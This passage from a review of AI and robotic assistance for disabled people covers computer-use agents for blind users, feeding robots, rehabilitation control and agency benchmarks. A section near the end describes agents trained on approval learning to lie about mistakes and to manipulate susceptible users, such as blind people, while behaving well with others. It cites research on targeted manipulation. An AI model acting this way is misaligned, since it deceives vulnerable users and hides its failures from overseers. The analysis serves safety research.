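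The 52.5% success rate also covers only tasks that participants were willing to hand over. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. The rate can also rise when users give up on a type of task after repeated failures. Suppose a user wants help with 80 simple edits, at which the agent succeeds 75% of the time, and 20 formatting tasks, at which it succeeds 25% of the time. If the user tries them all, the agent completes 65%. If the user abandons formatting after four attempts, the agent completes 61 of 84, or 73%, but the user gets no help with the other 16 tasks. The researchers also encouraged participants to give at least 10 commands a day, so participants may have delegated some tasks they normally would not have.

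In interviews, participants wanted help with more than finishing tasks. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." Participants wanted an agent to explain an unfamiliar screen before they decided what to do, or to get them past one obstacle and then let them carry on. Some wanted to learn how an application was organised so they could do the task themselves next time. They also wanted the agent to ask before deleting files or changing settings, much as Morae pauses when the user has a choice to make.

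### Working without a mouse

Most computer-use agents work as a sighted person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how blind and low-vision (BLV) people work, using recordings of eight sighted and eight BLV people doing the same 60 everyday tasks. The researchers then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under three conditions.

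| | Tasks completed | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 |
| BLV people | 85% | 211 |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard | 78% | 325 |
| Agent with keyboard only | 42% | 651 |
| Agent with magnified screen | 28% | 1,072 |

Blind and low-vision (BLV) participants never used the mouse and made about 179 key presses per task. Nearly three quarters of these only moved them from one control to another. They also took time to confirm that each action had worked. None of the eight managed to record a selected part of the screen, which all the sighted participants did by dragging the mouse. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since every BLV participant operated the researchers' laptop remotely, while five of the sighted participants used it in person. However, the researchers had checked beforehand that remote delays made no meaningful difference.

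The agent's success rate with a magnified screen is uncertain because Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report it as 28% but also report that the agent completed only two tasks in this condition, which would be 3%. In the keyboard-only test, the agent could still see the whole screen, so the test shows the effect of losing the mouse but not of relying on speech.

An agent can finish a task for a blind person without using the keyboard. But an agent that can use only the mouse cannot easily demonstrate a method the person could use, or take over a task and hand it back without losing the person's place on the screen.

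Even with a mouse, the agent was slower and less successful than the average blind or low-vision participant, though it could still save effort. A person who delegated every task and redid the failures would need about 371 seconds per task (325 + 0.217 × 211), but would work for only about 46 of those seconds, assuming they noticed every failure without having to check. In this study too, the agent often completed every step except the final click on "Save" or "Apply".

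Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of these tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5% of the commands in the diary study. The two studies connected the models to the computer differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, precise instructions and prepared files probably made the 60 tasks easier than the commands people gave in daily life.

### Guidance instead of automation

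An assistant can also tell people how to do a task and leave the actions to them. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AskEase, which works with the screen reader NVDA. When the user asks a question, AskEase collects a screenshot, the available controls, the screen reader's recent speech and the earlier conversation. It also looks up the software's documentation. A language model then gives keyboard instructions one step at a time. A user who gets stuck can press a shortcut for more help without writing another question.

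Twelve blind people, aged 21 to 44, each did two unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel with AskEase and two with their usual tools. They had 20 minutes for each pair. On average they completed 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools, a significant difference. They also reported less effort, physical demand and frustration with AskEase. The study tested how well AskEase helps with new tasks in a single session of about 80 minutes, so it didn't measure how much people would use it at home.

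Most participants usually used general AI assistants or search engines, which often gave mouse-based instructions. Only two participants told these tools that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. Part of AskEase's advantage therefore came from information that a general assistant could also use if given it.

AskEase's answers depended on how people described their problem. One participant wanted to pad a column of numbers with leading zeros so that each had seven digits. She asked how to make "rows of numbers" all "start with 0", and AskEase told her how to put a single zero in front of each. The users who most need guidance may make the least precise requests, because people who are new to a program often don't know its vocabulary.

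Step-by-step guidance didn't suit everyone. One participant, a software developer, normally used an AI coding agent, which edited the spreadsheet by writing programs. He finished both tasks with it in under eight minutes, but completed only one in 20 minutes with AskEase. Another participant said that after one guided attempt she could solve a similar problem herself. The study did not test whether she could, but learning to do a task independently is one reason someone might prefer guidance even when automation is faster.

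### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Physical help is harder to test at home, because the robot has to work close to a person's face in a room its designers haven't arranged. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot arm that picks up pieces of food with a fork. Users choose each bite on a phone or tablet, and can pause the robot or steer it themselves at any time.

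RL has a small role in this system. The robot has seven ways to pick up food and chooses among them with a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL. The bandit uses the food's appearance to estimate how well each movement will work, and adds a bonus for movements it has little data on. The robot then learns from the result. This improves how it uses the fork while leaving the person to decide what to eat and when.

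Six people with motor impairments, including one member of the research team, each ate a meal with the feeding robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The robot picked up the food on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. A bite typically took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The users resolved 47 problems themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. Users generally felt more independent and in control with the robot than with a carer.

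The team member, a 43-year-old man with quadriplegia, used the robot at home for 10 meals over five days. He sat in a wheelchair on some days and stayed in bed on others, so he adjusted the arm's positions for waiting, viewing the plate and approaching his face. In some lighting, the robot could not reliably detect his face, and he didn't want it to approach his eyes by itself, so he first steered it manually, which took many movements. He then found a resting position from which he could bring the fork to his mouth with one button that turned a single joint.

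The user benefited from being able to override the robot, and changing its settings made overriding it much less tiring. With manual control, he fed himself at all 10 meals, although the robot picked up at least 80% of bites autonomously at only five of them. The robot's autonomous success rate would have been a good measure of whether he could eat if he had not had manual control.

He could eat while watching television or having dinner with a carer, but not while working, because he types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing. Researchers set up the robot for every meal and monitored its software. He said it would be reasonable for his carers to feed him themselves if the setup took too long. So a robot that gives its user more independence may go unused if it creates too much work for someone else.

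*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) made personal settings easier to change on a robot that can feed people, bring them a drink and wipe their mouth. Users describe a change in ordinary language, and a language model converts it into an edit to the robot's behaviour tree, a structured set of steps and conditions. The system allows only certain kinds of edit and checks them for safety before the robot uses them.

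Two people tested FEAST in their own homes during a five-day study. One has multiple sclerosis, and the other has a spinal cord injury and can barely move their head. Each had one introductory meal and three test meals. They asked the robot to move faster, dip a strawberry deeper into whipped cream and stop talking. One wanted the arm to move back after every bite because it blocked their view of a companion. The other created a gesture for requesting food, holding their mouth open for longer, so that the robot would not mistake talking for a request.

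The language model sometimes misinterpreted requests. When one user asked to press a button after each sip, it applied the button to food and mouth-wiping as well. The user asked the system about its settings and corrected them over several attempts. Users need such explanations to control the system, because they can't correct a setting without knowing what it is. But they could reach the explanation page from only one screen, and over the six meals they asked researchers 20 questions.

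FEAST picked up 89% of bites and delivered 93% successfully, and researchers intervened 18 times. By default, it picked up the next bite if the user did nothing for 10 seconds. This saves effort for someone who finds buttons difficult, but it also treats inaction as a request. The robot then waited for the person to confirm they were ready and to open their mouth, so they could still refuse the food.

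Both users rated their control over the meal higher with FEAST than with a professional carer. But together these home trials involved three people and 16 meals, and all three people had helped design the robots they used. The results show that home use is possible with researchers present, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a new user's robot broke when no researchers were there to help.

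### Mistakes that users cannot see

People usually notice when a feeding robot drops food, but it can be much harder to tell when an AI system has described a picture incorrectly. In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind gathered predictions from 32 experts, who expected that AI descriptions could contain mistakes that would not be obvious to users.

The American Foundation for the Blind also surveyed 1,735 US adults that year, 1,070 of them with disabilities. *The AI Quagmire* (2026) presents the main findings and warns of overreliance on systems that may not yet be accurate. A second report, *Innovation for Access* (2026), examines how people use AI descriptions, captions and communication aids. Surveys can record only the mistakes that people noticed. To count the rest, researchers would have to check a sample of the descriptions against the original pictures.

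Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this difficulty should change how developers design and test agents. They propose accessibility alignment, meaning that an agent's goals, behaviour and evaluation should fit the abilities and circumstances of blind and visually impaired people. They identify four sources of difficulty, or stressors: users often can't verify what the agent tells them, mistakes can have serious consequences, listening takes attention away from other things, and assistance can expose private information.

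According to Hu and colleagues, these conditions lead to four kinds of failure. An agent may fail silently, acting on wrong information without revealing its uncertainty. It may invent a plausible answer when evidence is missing. It may take too much or too little initiative, for example by booking a ride to an unverified address or asking needless questions about something harmless. It may also give so much information, or give it at such a bad time, that the user misses a hazard.

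The usual measures can hide such failures. One navigation measure, success weighted by path length, scores a successful trip by dividing the shortest possible distance by the distance travelled. Suppose the shortest route to a pharmacy is 400 metres but crosses a dangerous road, while a safer route is 500 metres. The dangerous route scores 1 and the safer one 0.8. Hu and colleagues would instead measure how often the agent gives unsafe instructions. If 2 of its 40 instructions on the short route are unsafe, the rate is 5%, compared with 0% if all its instructions on the longer route are safe.

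An agent that says nothing also has an unsafe-instruction rate of 0%, so this rate alone can't show whether an agent is useful. Hu and colleagues add measures such as recovery from mistakes and the speed of instructions, but a test would still need to record how often people reach their destination.

For medicine labels, they recommend measuring accuracy on critical details, such as the dose. If an assistant reads a 50-word label to the user of the robot arm and gets only one word wrong, the dose, its word accuracy is 98%, but the answer could be dangerous. They would also measure whether the assistant declines to answer when it should. Suppose 20 of 100 photos are too blurred to read, and the assistant declines to read 25, including 15 of the blurred ones. Its abstention precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. It has guessed at five unreadable labels, and the user has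 to retake ten photos that were clear enough.

Researchers have started to test whether AI tools hold back when they can't answer reliably. ScienceNews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* describes work by Anders Søgaard and colleagues that deliberately included images and videos with too little information for a reliable answer. Søgaard considers the ability to hold back at least as important in an assistive tool as the ability to answer.

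### Will better general agents be enough?

Hu and colleagues argue that general progress alone will not solve these problems. An agent can do well on average across many tasks and still be unreliable for a particular group. A more confident and autonomous agent can even make things worse for people who can't easily detect its mistakes.

Suppose an agent is wrong in 20% of tasks, so its user checks everything and catches 90% of the mistakes. The user then misses mistakes in 2% of tasks. If a better agent is wrong in only 4% of tasks but the user stops checking, the user misses mistakes in 4%. Once the error rate falls below 2%, the user misses fewer mistakes than with the first agent, even without checking. General progress could therefore make missed mistakes more common for a while before making them less common.

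Much of the evidence from everyday use also supports the counterargument. Finding a hidden menu, remembering the font size and clicking "Save" are ordinary computer skills, and a more capable agent should be better at them for blind and sighted users alike. In A11y-CUA, the weaker model, Qwen3-VL, completed 20% of tasks with a mouse and none with the keyboard alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% and 42%. The gap between mouse and keyboard was larger for the stronger model, at 37 percentage points rather than 20, but it still did far better with the keyboard than the weaker model. Two models can't establish a trend, but this comparison gives no reason to think general ability is useless under accessibility constraints.

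Hu and colleagues' argument is stronger for preferences. An agent that operates a shopping site well still can't know which flavour of sparkling water a user wants today unless it has evidence or asks. Sun, Zhou and colleagues found that training an agent only for task success can also make it worse at following preferences.

Hu and colleagues support their position with 778 examples of assistance from 417 publications. The examples show which tasks researchers have studied, but not how often current agents fail or whether the failures persist as models improve, so the claim that scale alone cannot solve the problem remains unproven.

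Kodandaram and colleagues have released their participants' commands, so researchers can test successive models on them. They could measure how often each model completes a task and how often it falsely reports that it has finished or that an option doesn't exist. If false reports fell as quickly as other errors, that would support relying on general progress to reduce them. If they remained common as task success rose, developers would need to train against them directly. The commands leave out the banking and personal tasks that participants avoided, so researchers would also have to ask blind users whether they would now trust an agent with those.

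## Does assistance weaken skills or choices over time?

A wheelchair-mounted arm does a task for its user, while a rehabilitation robot helps a person practise a movement so that they can later do it alone. If the rehabilitation robot completes every movement, the person may stop trying, which defeats the purpose. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly with stroke survivors. Their work is a starting point for asking whether everyday assistance changes what people can do, or what they want.

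### Why people try less when a robot helps

*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement error is small. The person may not notice it. Suppose lifting a hand takes 10 newtons of force, and a stroke survivor supplies 5 while the robot adds the rest. If the person's force falls by 10% with each repetition and the robot makes up the difference, the person supplies only about 1.7 newtons after ten repetitions, although the hand still rises just as high.

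Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One tested an early version of the Lokomat, a robot for walking therapy, that did nothing to counter slacking. In the other, a robot moved people's wrists while they stayed passive. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) describes an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less. This correlation could also mean that people with less capacity to recover found it harder to keep up their effort.

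Assist-as-needed control tries to prevent slacking by reducing help as performance improves and increasing it as performance worsens. A simple version, called error reduction, lets the person stray a set distance from the correct path and pushes back only when they go beyond it. A therapist has to choose the distance and the strength of the push.

### AR3n: an RL agent that adjusts the help

Pareek, Nisar and Kesavadas (2023), in *AR3n*, gave this job to an RL agent. The person uses a small robot to trace shapes with a virtual pen. The agent observes how far the pen is from the correct line, now and over the previous half second, which makes 25 readings. It then chooses a gain between 0 and 1, and the robot pulls the pen towards the line with a force of 3 × gain × distance. The reward is

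reward = −(sum of the 25 errors)² / 25 − 0.45 × average force − 0.5 × (rate of change of gain)²

The first term penalises error, the second penalises help, and the third discourages the robot from switching its help on and off abruptly. Because the error is squared and the force is not, only large errors are worth correcting. If the pen stays 0.3 units from the line, the error penalty is 2.25, and pulling at full gain adds only 0.41. At 0.05 units, the penalty for pulling at full gain is 0.068, which exceeds the error penalty of 0.063.

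The agent trained on a simulated patient. One force moved the pen along the line, another pulled it back towards the line, and a random "wind" that changed every second or so pushed it off course. Training took about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer and involved no people.

Eight healthy adults aged 19 to 33 then traced shapes with their non-dominant hand and with the controls reversed, which made the task hard. They did one trial without help, one with help and a final one without. Four trained with AR3n and four with error reduction. Three of the AR3n group made significantly smaller errors in the final trial than in the first, and the fourth had started with the smallest error of all eight. Nobody in the error-reduction group improved significantly. They tended to rest against the edge of the permitted zone and let the robot hold them there.

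Four people per group is too few to establish that AR3n teaches better. The researchers also used one fixed setting for error reduction, which a therapist might have adjusted for each person. Each trial lasted about two minutes, with two-minute breaks in between, so the final trial measured what people could do almost immediately after training.

AR3n's reward does not measure learning. The agent chooses a gain 50 times a second with a discount factor γ of 0.5, so a reward a tenth of a second away counts for only 3% of an immediate one. If people learnt more with AR3n, it was a side effect of penalising help. *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) lists the difficulty of rewarding good rehabilitation, as opposed to accurate tracking, as one obstacle to using RL with patients.

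Error is also an incomplete measure of effort. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, point out that error stays small when a person slacks and the robot makes up the difference. Their controller measures the person's force in the direction of the task and adjusts its response to that force separately from the robot's help. When they cut the input force to 45%, their controller put the human contribution at 0.28, while two conventional controllers still put it above 0.5. They used the same artificial input for all three controllers, so the test shows that a robot can detect slacking but not that patients would slack less.

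### Gains in training and skills that last

A patient can do well with a robot's help and lose the benefit when the robot is gone. The invented figures below show how often two people succeed in reaching a cup. At the start, both succeeded 40% of the time without help.

| | With help, end of training | Without help, same day | Without help, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with robot A | 95% | 60% | 40% |
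| Trained with robot B | 80% | 60% | 58% |

Robot A looks better during training and no worse on the last day. Only the follow-up shows that its user kept nothing.

*An adaptive hand exoskeleton rehabilitation training system integrating virtual reality* (Cui, 2025) reports results from the first two kinds of measurement. Twenty-four stroke survivors trained for four weeks with a powered glove-like frame that gave less help as their scores rose. Assistance fell from 62% to 45%, while task success rose from 61% to 82%. Participants gained 9.1 points on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, a 66-point scale of arm movement. There was no control group, and some participants were only three months past their stroke, when they might have improved without the training. Cui calls for follow-up at three to six months.

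The evidence from controlled trials is less clear. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials in which both groups did the same exercises and only the robot's help differed. Across nine trials with 272 stroke survivors, the group with more or better-timed help improved by 0.43 standard deviations more, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.86. The trials measured improvement from before treatment to immediately after it.

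In one trial with 38 people, assist-as-needed training raised Fugl-Meyer scores by 4 points and constant guidance raised them by 2, a significant difference. Another trial, with 14 people who had spinal cord injuries, found no significant difference between assist-as-needed training and a fixed form of help. In a third, one group received enough help to succeed 82% of the time and the other enough to succeed 55% of the time. The two groups improved by similar amounts, so more help doesn't always mean less learning. Help may do little harm as long as the person keeps trying, and it may help people stay motivated when they would otherwise fail too often.

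*Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 earlier meta-analyses. Robot therapy improved arm movement more than conventional therapy did, but this advantage generally shrank or disappeared in follow-ups beyond 12 weeks, and there was no clear advantage in daily activities such as dressing. The conventional group may have caught up, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that patients who had robot therapy lost skills.

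Evidence on RL is even more limited. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* (2026) found eight studies that used RL to adjust exercise difficulty, and reports that patients in one of them had kept their gains 12 weeks later. *A narrative review of AI-driven stroke rehabilitation systems* (Taghi, Serrien and colleagues, 2026) also calls for studies of retention.

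### When less help is the wrong aim

All this work assumes that the person wants to recover a movement and has some chance of doing so. Many people who use a wheelchair-mounted arm have a permanent impairment and will not become able to lift a cup through practice. If their arm used AR3n's reward, it would use less force by leaving small errors uncorrected. It would then hold the cup less steadily, with no therapeutic benefit to the user.

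Assist-as-needed control can make later tasks harder for a user who puts in extra effort. Suppose a user steers unusually well one morning, so the agent reduces its help. By the afternoon, the user is tired and has to work harder for each drink. An agent that measures only steering cannot distinguish whether the user learnt something or used energy they needed for the rest of the day.

A person may also be able to recover a skill but not want to. A stroke survivor might practise writing every morning because they miss writing letters, but want the robot to handle their cup completely. Practising both could leave them too little energy for either. A robot that withdraws help with the cup "for their own good" overrides that decision, as the arm did when it brought pills because they were due.

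The disability-studies case for interdependence supports this user, because on that view relying on a robot is no more a failure than relying on a lift or a plumber. Jang and colleagues' question, "Do they get to decide?", applies to withdrawing help as much as to giving it. If a clinic or an insurer sets the schedule for reducing help, it is deciding how the user lives, even as the user does more tasks alone.

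One reply is that relying on a single product is different from relying on people and public services, because a company can raise its prices, end support or change the software, and the user may have no substitute. Moulam, for example, worries that a missed payment could leave an AAC user unable to speak. Others may adapt too. After a year of robot-assisted meals, carers may be out of practice at feeding the person, or a funding body may have cut the carers' hours.

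The risk that a robotic arm will fail is a good reason to have alternatives, but a weak reason to make people practise doing tasks without it. Suppose the arm is out of action on 2% of days, or about seven days a year. If a carer can step in on 90% of those days, the user goes without help on less than one day a year. Someone who cannot lift a cup can use a carer as a backup, but cannot rely on practice. The calculation assumes that the arm and the carer become unavailable independently. If a power cut disables both the arm and the phone used to call the carer, the user has no backup.

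Some skills, such as steering a robot arm manually, are worth keeping even when the impairment is permanent. In the home trial by Nanavati and colleagues, the user ate all ten meals with the robot because he could take over when the automation failed. A user who never steers the arm may lose this skill, so the robot could offer a short, optional practice session every few weeks.

### How an agent can learn to influence its user

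Assistance can also change what people choose and how they judge that help. An agent trained on its user's approval can earn more reward by improving its work or just by making it look better.

Suppose an assistant has ordered the wrong medicine and must report back. If it admits the mistake, users give it 2 points out of 5. If it says that everything went well, users give it 5 if they believe it and 0 if they discover the truth. A user who can easily check the order catches 80% of false reports, so lying averages 1 point, less than the 2 points for honesty. A blind user with equally good judgement catches only 10% because their screen reader can't read the order page, so lying averages 4.5 points. An assistant that can tell the two users apart would get the highest reward by lying only to the blind one.

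Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used RL to train language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learnt to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

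Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. If it affects 2% of users, an auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected users. Because the study used simulated users, it doesn't show how often this happens with real people. It does give designers a reason to test agents with people who can't easily check an agent's work, and to compare what the agent told them with what it did.

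Over longer periods, an agent could also gain by changing its user's tastes, because a user who is happy with anything gives better ratings than one with particular preferences. Whether the agent has an incentive to do this depends partly on the discount factor, γ. With one rating each evening and γ at 0.5, a better rating in a month's time is worth practically nothing today. With γ at 0.99, it is worth 74% as much as one tonight. This complicates fixing AR3n's short horizon. An agent has to look months ahead to value skills that last, but if its reward is approval, looking ahead also gives it an incentive to shape what the user will approve of. A long horizon is safer with a reward the agent can't raise by persuading the user, such as how well the person does without help on a task they chose to learn.

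### What HumanAgencyBench measures

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well 25 language models support human agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future willfully through action. They chose six behaviours and had GPT-4.1 write and filter 500 user messages for each. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked each response out of 10, deducting points for specified faults. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

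| Behaviour | What the model should do | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
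| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to act as a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Scores didn't rise steadily with newer models. The latest ones tested asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for some versions of Claude 3.5 to 13% for Claude 4 Sonnet. All these models are now more than a year old.

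The benchmark can show whether a developer's changes have made a particular behaviour more or less common. It provides little evidence about assistive use, because each test is a single message in English from a simulated user. The tests don't cover what happens when a person acts on the reply, tires of answering questions or comes back a month later. A model could get full marks and still put the pill box out of reach when controlling a robot arm.

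Some of the criteria would also need to change for disabled users. A clarifying question that takes one person two seconds to answer may take someone else two minutes. The learning tests involve students who ask for guidance, but a model that treated every request that way would withhold help from people who just want the answer. A person may also have good reasons to delegate a decision. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a training target and recommend studying longer interactions.

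### Safeguards that work over months

User-set learning goals most directly address unwanted fading. For each task, the user could choose between "do it for me" and "help me practise", and switch at any time. In AR3n's reward, this would mean keeping the 0.45 penalty on force for writing and setting it to zero for the cup. The setting protects the user only if the choice is free. If an insurer pays for the arm only while the user is "making progress", the user may feel forced to choose practice.

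Periodic review can reveal changes too slow to notice from day to day. A three-monthly summary might show that the user had water on 28 of the last 30 evenings, but the robotic arm moved first on 25 of them. The user might be content with that, or might realise that they used to have tea. Since the agent may have influenced the user's current preferences, the review should include what the user said they wanted at the start. Someone independent of the manufacturer should be able to check the underlying records.

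Once a user notices a problem, the quickest remedy is to undo the agent's changes. The user could restore last month's version, or clear a habit the agent has learnt, with one command. But restoring the software won't strengthen a weakened grip or bring back a carer who has moved away, so users should hear about such risks before they rely on the device.

Designers can't tell from any of these measures whether an agent generally weakens skills or narrows choices. To find out, researchers need to follow people for months. They could recruit people who want to practise a task, randomly assign them to help that gradually decreases or help that stays constant, and test them without the robot at the start, at the end of training and three to six months later. For people who don't want to practise, researchers should instead record whether they still do the things they care about, how often they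 start an activity themselves, and what happens on days when the device is unavailable. Researchers should also follow people who stop using the device, who may have stopped because it took away something they wanted to keep.
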